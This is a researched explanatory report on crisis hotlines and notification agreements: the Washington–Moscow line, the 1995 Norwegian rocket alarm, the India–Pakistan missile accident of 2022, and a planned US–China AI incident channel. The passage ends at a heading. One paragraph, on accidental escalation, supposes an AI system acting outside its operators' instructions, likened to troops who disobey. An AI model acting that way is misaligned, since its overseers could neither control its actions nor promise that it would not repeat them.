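# US–China crisis hotlines and AI safety talks: how they work and what they have achieved

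## What hotlines and dialogues are meant to prevent

A hotline is a direct communication link that two governments or militaries keep ready for crises. The United States and the Soviet Union opened the first in 1963, after learning during the Cuban missile crisis how slowly messages could travel through embassies. India and Pakistan, the two Koreas, and the United States and China later set up their own. Governments have also agreed to warn each other of missile tests and accidents, sent officers to regular meetings, and let academics and retired generals talk when serving officials would not. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, but they have not published an agreed definition of the term.

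Hotlines and dialogues are meant to prevent miscalculation, which is a harmful decision, such as an attack or an escalation, based on a false belief about what the other side did, intends or can do. A telephone call is unlikely to stop a government that reads its rival correctly and chooses to attack anyway. Governments may choose war even when their prospects look poor. *War and Misperception* (Jervis 1988) recalls that Japan attacked Russia in 1904 although its army gave itself an even chance of winning and its navy expected to lose half its forces. Japan's leaders thought their military position would only get worse.

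### Where the false belief comes from

False beliefs of this sort come mainly from false information, misread intent, accidents, and a country's loss of control over its own forces or systems. These sources differ in who holds the fact that would correct the mistake, which is the important difference when designing a channel.

*False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett's RAND paper on the United States and Russia, describes how false information could start a conflict if one country mistakes a training exercise, a weather phenomenon or a malfunction for a nuclear attack. Leaders would have only minutes to judge such a warning, according to the William J. Perry Project's *nuclear miscalculation*, and errors of this kind nearly led to a Soviet launch in 1983. In principle, a message from the supposed attacker could clear up the mistake completely, because that country knows it has launched nothing.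 But it has no reason to call if it has had no alarm itself, so the country that believes it is under attack has to make the call and get an answer it can believe within those few minutes.

Misread intent is harder to prevent, because the event is real and somebody ordered it. In 1995 NATO planners in Bosnia used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target because the weapon suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND study that recounts the episode, classes such cases as inadvertent escalation, in which a government acts deliberately but does not realise that it has crossed a line its adversary considers important. Threats cannot deter a government from escalating if it does not know it is doing so. Its adversary has to explain where the line is before it can find out whether deterrence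 is also needed.

Messages do this less often than one would hope. In 1950 Beijing tried to warn Washington that it would enter the Korean War if UN forces kept advancing north. The warning was too subtle, the Americans missed it, and Beijing did not realise they had. Sometimes neither side sees the danger beforehand, so neither knows there is anything to say. There are also useful messages that no government would send. A Soviet leader could hardly have told NATO that a conventional war in Europe might leave the Soviet Union exposed to a nuclear first strike, though an American political scientist could publish that argument.

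Hotlines look more promising for accidents. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers attacked London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. In a case like this, the side that made the mistake can explain it once it has found out what its own crews did, and a quick explanation may be enough to prevent retaliation. However, London might not have believed an explanation from Berlin in the middle of a war.

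*Dangerous Thresholds* also classes escalation as accidental when soldiers act against their leaders' wishes, either because the orders were unclear or because they ignored them. An explanation is worth less in these cases, because a leader may truthfully say "We did not order this", and may be believed, but still can't promise that the same unit won't do it again in an hour. An AI system acting outside its operators' instructions would create the same difficulty. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, draws on Cold War thinking to ask whether AI-enabled capabilities raise the risk of inadvertent escalation.

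A message can resolve a crisis caused by false information or an accident if it arrives quickly and the other side believes it. It can correct misread intent when somebody has noticed the misreading. It can at most give the two sides more time to deal with a loss of control.

*Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that leaders often hold back even after people have died. American policymakers did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down a US spy plane in 1962, and no US–Iranian war followed the drone strike by an Iranian-backed group that killed three American soldiers in January 2024. The paper is right to caution against assuming that leaders stumble into war. But hotlines may still help, because leaders can choose war on the basis of a false belief. Washington misjudged Beijing in Korea, even though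 Washington chose to advance and Beijing chose to intervene. The paper itself recommends that rivals keep direct or indirect communication open to reduce the risk of misinterpretation.

### The types of channel

The main types differ in who talks, how fast, and about what. The speeds here are rough.

| Channel | Who talks | How fast | About what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' hotline | Heads of state or government | Minutes to hours | A crisis that is outrunning the embassies |
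| Military line | Defence ministers, commanders or duty officers | Minutes, if someone answers | Incidents between forces |
| Notification agreement | Designated offices on each side | Before a planned event, or soon after an accident | Events that the agreement defines |
| Working group | Officers and officials below the top | Months between meetings | Procedures, past incidents, how to use the other channels |
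| Track 1 | Officials only | Weeks to years | Whatever governments are ready to discuss formally |
| Track 1.5 | Officials in a private capacity, with outside experts | Weeks to years | Ideas that officials cannot yet put forward |
| Track 2 | Non-officials only | Weeks to years | The same, with fewer constraints |

The American proposal for the 1963 link would have reserved it for emergencies, such as a military crisis that directly threatened one of the two states and moved too fast for normal consultation. According to the State Department's account in *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the agreement itself made each government responsible for keeping its own end running and for delivering messages promptly to its head of government. The duty to deliver matters because a hotline is much less useful if the officer who receives a message has no authority to wake anyone.

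A direct line between leaders also has drawbacks. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, notes that it cuts out most of the government and the military, and can move faster than the diplomacy and intelligence that leaders would need to understand the situation. Haste may itself be the danger, and a little ambiguity sometimes lets a government back down without admitting it. A leader can also use the line to threaten or deceive.

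Military lines exist partly so that leaders don't have to call each other. If two navies can sort out a collision between themselves, Miller argues, the incident may never grow into a crisis. A notification agreement goes further by committing each side to tell the other about a defined kind of event. The two governments decide when they sign which events merit a call, so neither has to make that decision during an emergency. Such agreements are a common form of confidence-building measure, a step that makes each side's conduct easier to understand without limiting its forces. Officers can use working groups, which don't carry urgent messages, to agree on who calls whom, in what language, and what the caller should be ready to say.

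A dialogue's track number indicates who takes part. In Track 1.5 talks, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), officials can depart from their talking points, try out a policy idea and hear the other side's reaction. Track 2 talks exclude officials, which sometimes makes it easier to get past an impasse. Neither kind binds a government, and both have little effect unless participants pass on what they learn to people in office through briefings, memos or articles. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) cites a US–China dialogue on nuclear strategy that ran from 2004 to 2019 and included think-tank experts, retired officials and serving officials. Over years, such dialogues can help governments understand each other better, but they are of little use during a false alarm.

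An agreement to build a hotline also may not produce a working one. India and China reportedly agreed on a hotline in 2010, but according to Miller it still appeared to be pending a decade later because the two sides could not settle the details. Existing hotlines may fail for technical, diplomatic or policy reasons, according to *To the Point of Failure* (2022), published by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). The institute found some secure systems so archaic that senior leaders text each other on commercial messaging apps instead.

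### Why a rival might not believe the message

Enemies have reason to be honest with each other about some things. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had a common interest in avoiding false alarms, panic, misunderstanding and loss of control, and that this interest did not depend on trust. But a common interest does not guarantee that either side will believe the other, even if the hotline works and the right person answers.

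*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, is the standard account of why rational governments fight even though war is costly and they should be able to find a settlement that both prefer. Suppose two states must divide $100, and a war over the money would cost each of them $20. If both think the odds are even, war is worth $50 minus $20, or $30, to each, and any division that leaves both with more than $30 beats fighting. If both are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them. But they cannot both be right, and they could find that out by sharing what they know. A lack of information therefore cannot be the whole explanation, because something must also stop them from sharing it.

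Fearon's answer is that states have private information and incentives to misrepresent it. Each government knows things about its own strength and willingness to fight that the other does not, and each gains in bargaining by seeming tougher than it is. In his model, state A decides how much to seize without knowing how bad a war would be for state B, and B then gives way or goes to war. B could first announce what it would fight for. But if a particular announcement led A to take less, B would make it whether or not it meant it. A can foresee this, so it learns nothing from the announcement. Fearon proves that when B loses nothing by making the announcement, and A does not choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says and the risk of war does not change.

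Economists call a statement of this kind cheap talk. The July crisis of 1914 shows how little it can achieve. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, timely and sent to the right government, but it made little impression. The German leadership knew that Russia would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, so a faster line would not have made the warning more convincing. On 18 July the German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

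A government can get around this problem by sending a costly signal, which is an action that a less determined government would not want to take. Fearon's examples are building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops abroad, and publicly taking a position that would be damaging at home to abandon. Most of these are awkward to use in a crisis. Mobilising troops, for example, is convincing because it creates a real risk of war, so it can cause the war it was meant to prevent.

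A channel can more safely carry signals that the receiver can check against its own radar or satellite records, such as a launch time, a position or a serial number. But the facts that would convince an adversary are often the ones a military most wants to hide. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan knew far better than Russia how good Japan's army was. The Russians had no reason to believe a bare assurance, and showing them how Japan planned to win would have made it less likely to win. Schelling noticed that ancient despots got around this problem by deliberately exchanging spies so that authentic information could get through.

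Fearon's result also has limits. He allows that states which deal with each other repeatedly, in similar enough situations, can build a reputation that makes their statements credible. Robert Trager's *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (2010) shows that the result changes when states bargain over more than one issue at a time. In his model, costless statements can dramatically change what the other side believes and does. Erik Gartzke replied to Fearon in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, so explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

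Reputation is probably the most important of these qualifications for hotlines. A call after an accident also differs from the announcement in Fearon's model, because the caller wants to convey that it is making no demand. But an attacker trying to delay a response would have good reason to say the same thing.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a military detects something that it thinks has a 30% chance of being an attack. The other side then calls to say it was an accident. There is a 90% chance that an innocent government would make that call, and a 60% chance that an attacker would.

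Imagine 1,000 such events, 300 of them attacks and 700 innocent. The attackers make 180 calls (300 × 0.6) and the innocent make 630 (700 × 0.9). Of the 810 calls, 180 come from attackers, which is about 22%. This is Bayes' rule, and the same steps give the other results:

| What the other side does | How often an innocent side does this | How often an attacker does this | Chance of attack, starting from 30% |
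|---|---|---|---|
| Calls with a bare assurance | 90% | 60% | about 22% |
| Calls with checkable facts | 90% | 10% | about 5% |
| Stays silent, though it normally calls | 10% | 40% | about 63% |
| Stays silent, as it normally does | 90% | 95% | about 31% |

How much a message changes the chance depends on the ratio between the two middle columns. The bare assurance helps a little, but only because the example assumes that four in ten attackers don't bother to lie. If attackers called as readily as the innocent, the chance would stay at 30%, as in Fearon's cheap talk. Checkable facts help far more because few attackers can supply them.

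When a government reliably calls after accidents, its silence doubles the estimate to 63%. That is useful if the government has chosen not to call, but dangerous if the line has broken down, because an innocent government then looks guilty. When a government hardly ever calls or answers, its silence moves the estimate by only about one percentage point, so the other side learns almost nothing from it.

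Whether the call prevents a strike depends on the estimate at which the receiving government would strike back. If it would do so at any estimate above 25%, a bare assurance is just enough to stop it. If it would do so at anything above 10%, only the checkable facts are enough. If it would have waited at 30% anyway, the call may still be welcome, but it hasn't prevented a strike.

That last possibility makes the historical record hard to interpret. A crisis in which leaders talked and no war followed is weak evidence that talking helped, since leaders often hold back without it. Correcting a false belief need not favour peace either. Jervis observes that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought him much earlier. The evidence to look for is a decision that leaders had made or were about to make, and then changed once the message came. For any crisis in which a channel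 existed, the questions are therefore whether anyone used it, whether the message reached someone who could decide, and whether it changed a decision.

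## The Washington–Moscow hotline and the agreements built around it

On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a messenger brought the US embassy in Moscow a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to President John F. Kennedy. The letter arrived at 9:43 a.m. Washington time, but translating it and getting it to the White House through the State Department took more than eleven hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The next day Khrushchev broadcast his reply on Radio Moscow rather than wait for the embassies. Kennedy (1962), in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, answered another broadcast on 28 October "even though the official text has not yet reached me". The White House released his answer at 4:35 p.m., about half an hour before the State Department telegraphed it to Moscow. Radio was quick, but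 it meant the two leaders were negotiating in public as they tried to avoid a nuclear war.

Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, suggested the hotline to US officials in 1958. The United States formally proposed it to the Soviet Union in April 1962, but the talks stalled until after the Cuban missile crisis that October. The United States submitted a new paper in December, and the Soviet Union accepted it in April 1963, to Washington's surprise. The two governments signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June, and the line opened on 30 August. The American Presidency Project's *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow* (1963) calls it a first step towards reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation".

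### The design

The 1963 hotline was a pair of teleprinter stations. The negotiators had considered a telephone and rejected it. According to Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, they did so because a leader on the telephone might decide in haste, lose his temper or phrase something badly, and an interpreter might make it worse. Text gave both sides time to think about what they had read and what they were about to send.

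Each government wrote in its own language and left the translation to the other. Each station therefore had two Latin-alphabet machines and two Cyrillic ones, according to the Crypto Museum. This arrangement gives the receiving side the sender's exact words, which it can discuss with its own linguists.

The main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. If it failed, the operators could switch to a radio circuit through Tangier. They encrypted the traffic with one-time tapes, strips of random characters that each side used once and then discarded. The method is secure and did not require either government to show the other its cipher machines.

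Operators also tested the line every hour with harmless passages of text, Washington on the even hours and Moscow on the odd ones. If the other side failed to reply soon after a successful test, a broken cable was unlikely to be the reason.

TIME's *Untangling the Hot Line* reports that static and bad weather sometimes knocked out the hotline, though never when either side had something urgent to send. In 1971 the two governments agreed to add two satellite circuits. FAS's *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* specifies that the United States would provide one through Intelsat and the Soviet Union the other through its Molniya II satellites, so that neither country depended on the other's technology. The satellites came into use in 1978. Fax machines, added in 1986, let leaders send maps and drawings, and email followed in 2008. Miller cites Desmond Ball's 1991 finding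 that, even with the Cold War upgrades, the line could not have kept Moscow and Washington connected through a strategic nuclear exchange.

### The 1967 war

The hotline's use in June 1967 is the one historians know best, because the US government has declassified the messages. In the three weeks before the Six-Day War, Egypt expelled UN peacekeepers from Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Lyndon Johnson wrote to each other about the crisis through their embassies rather than over the hotline. On 5 June Israel attacked Egypt. At 7:59 that morning Washington received a hotline message from Kosygin, the first substantive one since the line opened, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

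The start was clumsy. When the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, discovered that the US terminal was in the Pentagon, he had technicians extend the line to the White House, according to the website The Liberty Incident. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, later gave his memories of the week to a White House aide, Nathaniel Davis, whose *Memorandum of Conversation* records that the Soviets kept asking whether Johnson was physically at the machine. The American operators asked their Moscow counterparts how to address Kosygin, and so the president's first message went to "Comrade Kosygin". The Soviets wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them.

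The two leaders exchanged 19 messages in six days, and the Americans used the line once more to repeat a telegram from the secretary of state. On 6 June Kosygin asked for a ceasefire together with a withdrawal to the old armistice lines. Johnson backed a similar formula in his reply five hours later. Kosygin sent no answer for the next eight hours, during which the Soviet ambassador to the UN agreed to a ceasefire without a withdrawal. Thompson thought the ambassador had accepted something Kosygin "now wanted to get away from", and that Washington would probably have conceded the withdrawal. According to Simon and Simon, however, the Soviet foreign minister had authorised the ambassador to accept a simple ceasefire as a fallback. In both accounts Moscow could reach the White House faster than it could instruct its own mission in New York, and its allies may have got a worse resolution as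 a result.

Johnson had also complained on the hotline that the Soviet press was accusing American aircraft of fighting alongside Israel. He told Kosygin to check, since "you know where our carriers are". American diplomats had made the same complaint through the embassy with little effect, but this time Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean. They reported no American involvement, and the charge disappeared from Soviet newspapers. A statement the Soviets could verify for themselves had changed what they did, but not what Kosygin believed, since he had never accepted the story. Kosygin did not tell Johnson what the inquiry had found, and American diplomats went on rebutting the accusation.

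The line served its intended purpose on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off the coast of Sinai. The US Navy sent aircraft towards the ship, and Soviet commanders who saw them could have concluded that the United States was joining the war. Johnson told Kosygin where the aircraft were going and that they were only investigating. Kosygin passed this on to Egypt and told Johnson that he had. Thompson said the message had made "a big impression on the Russians".

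Two days later the line carried a threat. Israel was advancing into Syria despite a UN ceasefire, and Kosygin warned that unless it stopped within hours the Soviet Union would take whatever steps were necessary, "including military". Thompson went back to the Russian text to make sure that those words were really in it. The State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* preserves the times at which the messages moved:

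| Sent, Washington time | From | Substance | Reached Johnson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:48 | Kosygin | Israel must stop, or the Soviet Union will act, by force if necessary | 9:05 |
| 9:39 | Johnson | Washington is pressing Israel, which seems to be complying; please speak to Syria | |
| 9:44 | Kosygin | Israel is still moving towards Damascus | 10:05 |
| 10:58 | Johnson | Israel regards the ceasefire as in effect; please confirm that you have spoken to Syria | |
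| 11:31 | Kosygin | Moscow has just contacted Damascus | 11:43 |
| 11:58 | Johnson | Let us now work for a lasting peace | |

The ultimatum took 17 minutes, including translation, to get from the Moscow machine to the president. The men in the White House Situation Room spent most of the time before the reply trying to find out what Israel was doing and worrying that a polite answer would look like surrender. Johnson sent a polite answer anyway. According to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*, which records the recollections of the CIA director, Richard Helms, Johnson also ordered the Sixth Fleet to turn towards the eastern Mediterranean. Helms had pointed out that Soviet submarines shadowing the fleet would report the turn to Moscow at once, so it served as a warning alongside the reassuring message on the hotline.

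Historians disagree about what ended the crisis. Israel had taken the Golan Heights by then and was ready to stop. The Soviet threat halted the Israeli advance, according to a History News Network article whose author co-wrote *Foxbats over Dimona*, a revisionist history of Soviet conduct in the war. Simon and Simon mostly credit the Americans who stayed calm for the peaceful ending. According to Thompson, some senior US officials later wondered whether they should have let Israel go on to Damascus, so their restraint that morning can't be taken for granted.

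### Threats and false statements, 1971 to 1980

During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, helped draft a hotline message for President Richard Nixon. By his own account, its purpose was to keep up the pressure on Moscow. In it, Nixon told the Soviets that little time remained to avoid "consequences neither of us want".

When Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had been corresponding for two years, and other channels had become faster than the hotline. Simon and Simon (2020), in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, count 30 messages between the two men that month, only eight of them on the hotline. Brezhnev first used it on 23 October, to complain that Israel was ignoring a ceasefire he had just negotiated with Washington. The next day he sent the most dangerous message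 of the war by another route, proposing a joint force to save the encircled Egyptian Third Army and saying that Soviet troops might go alone if the Americans declined. He apparently expected Nixon to read this as a plea, but Washington read it as a threat and raised the alert level of its forces worldwide. Brezhnev did not use the hotline again until 26 October, when the ceasefire was taking hold.

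President Jimmy Carter used the line more freely than anyone before him, beginning six exchanges between 1977 and 1980. Simon and Simon (2024) reconstruct these exchanges from American archives and memoirs in *Emotion norm violations in small communities*. The first was about arms-control talks, not a crisis. It alarmed the Soviets, who replied through the embassies and privately asked him not to do it again.

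Carter's message of February 1979 shows how a hotline message can fail to convey what its sender intended. China had invaded Vietnam, a Soviet ally, two weeks after its leader Deng Xiaoping visited the United States, and Carter wanted to assure Brezhnev that he had not conspired with Deng. The hotline existed to correct such misreadings, but the message never mentioned collusion. It condemned the invasion, appealed for restraint on all sides and hinted that Moscow shared the blame. Carter believed that he had sent the reassurance, but Brezhnev replied by asking whether the timing of Deng's visit was "a simple coincidence".

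Later that year both leaders used the line to say things they had reason to know were untrue. In September Carter told Brezhnev that a Soviet brigade in Cuba had caused a genuine crisis. Privately he did not think so, because the brigade had been there since 1962 and his advisers had told him that American intelligence had lost track of it. In December Carter sent the sharpest message of his presidency, demanding that Soviet troops leave Afghanistan. Brezhnev answered that they had come at the request of the Afghan government. Carter wrote in the margin that the leaders who had supposedly made the request were dead. He then called Brezhnev a liar on television, but Soviet troops stayed in both Afghanistan and Cuba.

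### How much credit the line deserves

Two weeks after the 1967 war, Johnson told Kosygin that their messages had "managed to alleviate the situation". In a 2017 article, Simon and Simon consider this partly right. They think Moscow treated the hotline as one diplomatic tool among several and used it to share facts, gain time, assign blame and make threats.

In their 2020 article, Simon and Simon judge the hotline more favorably. They argue that it emerged from the Cuban crisis as a symbol, which explains why leaders kept using it after other channels had overtaken it, and why a suspicious leader would believe a message on the hotline that he had dismissed from an ambassador. A leader who uses the line is acting as if he trusts the other and inviting him to do the same. Simon and Simon call this altercasting, which means changing one's own role to draw the other person into a matching one.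 They argue that it works when both leaders see a crisis, keep the exchange private, and do not already trust each other. The resulting trust is limited and lasts no longer than the crisis, but it may be enough for each leader to accept that the other does not want a nuclear war.

If they are right, a hotline message can be credible, because a leader who lies on the hotline damages something he will need later. The press charges of June 1967 fit the theory, since Johnson's complaint had an effect over the hotline that it hadn't had through the embassy. Kosygin's opening message fits badly. The same two scholars argued in 2017 that it was probably a diversion. It lacked urgency and mentioned only the fighting between Israel and Egypt, hours after Syria and Jordan had joined in, which suggests that someone had drafted it before the war. In 2020 they presented the same message as his first move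 towards trust. If specialists with access to the archives can read the message both ways, Johnson is unlikely to have been certain what it meant.

The choice of cases is also a problem, because the two crises Simon and Simon studied in detail, 1967 and 1973, both ended without a superpower war. They say that this suits an early stage of research, that Soviet documents are scarce, and that deterrence, the balance of forces and pressure on Israel may also explain the outcome. Neither superpower wanted to fight the other in either year. In 1973 the leaders got through the most dangerous night without using the hotline.

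The case for the line is strongest where speed mattered. The *Liberty* message was useful because it could reach Moscow while the aircraft were still in the air. On 10 June 1967 Kosygin set a deadline of a few hours, which messages at the pace of October 1962 would have missed. The line delivered his threat in time for Johnson to answer it, but Johnson himself decided to answer calmly and make no threat in return.

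### Agreements on what to send

The 1963 memorandum left each government free to decide when to send a message. On 30 September 1971, the day they agreed on the satellite circuits, the two governments signed an agreement on measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war through accidents. It required each to notify the other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, if the incident could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also had to notify the other if its warning radars picked up unidentified objects, or if it saw signs of interference with the radars, and this could lead to war. Both promised advance notice of missile launches that would leave their territory in the other's direction. They were to use the hotline for urgent messages.

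The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 aimed to prevent dangerous encounters between Soviet and American warships, which had spent years shadowing, crowding and occasionally hitting each other. In May 1967, the US destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, to signal their intentions with agreed codes, and not to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other's ships. Naval attachés passed on the details of any incidents, and officers from both navies met every year to review them, which let the navies raise complaints with each other without involving ministers.

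In the 1980s the American negotiation scholar William Ury and others proposed a joint centre for managing crises. The two governments instead agreed in September 1987 that each would open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in its own capital, the American one in the State Department and the Soviet one in the defence ministry, with staff on duty around the clock and a dedicated link between them. The centres exchange notices in fixed formats. A launch notice has the same fields in the same order every time, so the duty officer who receives it can see immediately what kind of event it concerns and does not have to judge the sender's tone. The centres went on to handle routine arms control paperwork, which gives their staff daily practice with a system they might need in an emergency.

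The launch notice took its present form in May 1988, when the two governments agreed to announce every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead. Each notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will come down. The 1971 promise had covered only missiles flying beyond the launching country's borders towards the other country. An officer who detects a launch that matches a notice has good reason to think it is not an attack.

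### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, on Norway's northern coast, to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw a fast, multi-stage object rising from waters where American missile submarines might operate. It looked to them like a single missile that could open an attack by blinding Russia's radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, and an aide opened the briefcase through which he could authorise a nuclear launch. Within minutes the Russians could tell that the rocket was heading away from them. It fell into the sea near Spitsbergen, as planned.

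Norway had announced the launch weeks before, but the notice never got from the Russian foreign ministry to the radar crews. The 1988 agreement covered only American and Soviet strategic missiles, so Norway had sent its warning through diplomats, for whom a scientific rocket was routine. A notice to the risk reduction centre would at least have reached the ministry the radar crews belonged to.

Analysts still disagree about how dangerous those minutes were. Yeltsin talked about the briefcase in public the next day, which may have been partly for show. Relations with Washington were also good enough that a surprise attack made little sense. If the same radar track had appeared in October 1962, the Russians might have been slower to dismiss it.

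The obvious remedy was for each side to share its early-warning data with the other. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to build a centre in Moscow where their officers would do this side by side, but they never opened it.

### The cyber line and the war in Ukraine

In June 2013 Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended the system to computer attacks. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical data, the risk reduction centres would carry urgent questions about incidents, and a new telephone line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official of the Russian Security Council.

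The Obama administration used the centres for this purpose on 31 October 2016, to warn Moscow against interfering in the coming presidential election. The message travelled through the channel between the centres, although press reports described it as a call on the "red phone". Its effect is unclear, because American officials saw no attack on the voting but couldn't tell whether Moscow had ever planned one. Until election day, WikiLeaks went on publishing emails that Russian intelligence had stolen from the Democrats. Moscow denied any part in the hacking. A launch notice is useful because the receiving country can check it against its radar, but Washington had no comparable way to test Moscow's denial.

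After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the two militaries opened another telephone line, between the US European Command in Germany and the Russian defence ministry, to prevent accidental clashes between their forces. Nine months into the war, American officials said they had used it once, to raise concerns about Russian operations near critical infrastructure in Ukraine. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the secure link between the two presidents existed but that nobody was using it.

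Launch notices continued after other cooperation between the two countries broke down. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic nuclear weapons. Moscow stopped sending the notifications that the treaty required but said it would keep to the 1988 agreement on launch notices. On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile could carry nuclear warheads, and an American warning officer would have had only minutes to guess whether it did. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that Russia didn't have to announce the launch, because the missile's range put it outside the agreement, but that Moscow had sent a notice through the risk reduction centre half an hour beforehand. The Pentagon confirmed receiving a notice. New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending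 its provisions for inspections and data exchanges, but the 1988 agreement has no expiry date.

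## India and Pakistan: a missile fired by accident in 2022 and a ceasefire call in 2025

India and Pakistan have much the same crisis tools as Washington and Moscow, but far less time to use them. A defence analyst told AFP, in a 2005 report carried by SpaceWar, that a missile takes three or four minutes to fly from one country to the other.

The hotline India and Pakistan use most connects their directors-general of military operations (DGMOs), the generals who run operations from each army's headquarters. By custom, their offices speak every week, even when nothing has happened. In August 2005 the two governments decided to upgrade this line and open another between their foreign secretaries, the senior civil servants in each foreign ministry, according to Rediff's *Indo-Pak to notify before missile tests* (2005).

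Two agreements specify what each side must tell the other. Under the *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles*, signed in October 2005, a country planning a test must give at least three days' notice of a five-day launch window. The foreign ministries send these notices to each other on a standard form. The launch site and flight path must stay at least 40 kilometres from the border, and the planned impact area at least 75. The agreement covers only surface-to-surface ballistic missiles. It leaves out cruise missiles, although Pakistan had tested its first one two months before the signing. A Pakistani diplomat told Arms Control Today that the agreement's limits reflected reservations on both sides and that he hoped broader commitments would follow.

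India and Pakistan signed the *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons* in February 2007. It resembles the 1971 US–Soviet accident agreement. Each country must notify the other "immediately" of a nuclear-weapons accident that could spread fallout across the border or start a nuclear war, and the agreement lists both hotlines as ways to do this. It runs for five years at a time. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in 2017 that the two countries had extended it to 2022, and the Indian High Commission in Islamabad said the previous term ended on 20 February. The extension therefore ran out about two weeks before India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan.

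### Seven minutes on 9 March 2022

At 18:43 Pakistani time, air force radar operators picked up an object 104 kilometres inside India, flying at more than twice the speed of sound. It headed south-west, turned towards Pakistan, crossed the border three minutes after detection and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 18:50. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) pieces together this timeline from official statements and concludes that the object was very likely a BrahMos, a cruise missile that India developed with Russia. It carried no warhead, and it damaged some property but hurt nobody. The federation knows of one earlier accident of this kind between nuclear powers, in 1986, when a Soviet missile landed in China.

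Pakistani officers placed the start of the flight near the Indian town of Sirsa, but Indian officials later put the launch near Ambala, about 175 kilometres away. The Caravan's *Playing with Fire* (2022) reports that senior Pakistani officers believed it was a test missile that had strayed on its way to a firing range in Rajasthan. Indian defence sources have since said that it was flying the route it would have taken in a war. If that is true, the Pakistani officers' mistake made retaliation less likely.

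Pakistan did not try to shoot the missile down. Its air defence centre grounded military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours and reportedly put frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert until 14 March. Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile back but stopped because an initial assessment suggested that something was wrong. Pakistani officials have said publicly only that they took whatever tactical actions they had to take.

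According to Bloomberg's sources, Indian air force officers shut down their missile systems to prevent another launch, but nobody used the hotline. Pakistan had no way of knowing about this precaution. On 10 March a Pakistani military spokesman showed journalists a map of the flight. A congressional staffer told The Caravan that officials at the Indian embassy in Washington dismissed the story as a fabrication. India acknowledged the launch on 11 March, two days after it happened. DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022) records that India blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable". The next day Pakistan summoned India's senior diplomat in Islamabad, rejected these "simplistic explanations" and demanded a joint investigation.

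Some Indian journalists, quoting unnamed officials, reported that India had told Pakistan about the missile soon after the launch. Dawn reported that Pakistan denied this. The Indian account is hard to believe. The Wire, an Indian news site, noted that the officials would not say whom India had told or when, and that the Indian government had not publicly contradicted Pakistan's complaint.

India investigated alone, and in August 2022 its air force announced that it had dismissed three officers for causing the launch by departing from standard procedures, according to Janes (2022). One of the three sued. In its reply to the court, summarised by The Economic Times, the air force said that a mobile launcher was due to join a road convoy as part of an inspection, and that the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors attached to the junction box. The dismissed officer says that others overrode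 on-screen safety warnings. The air force calls his accusations against the more senior of them baseless. These findings do not explain why nobody telephoned Pakistan.

### Why nobody called

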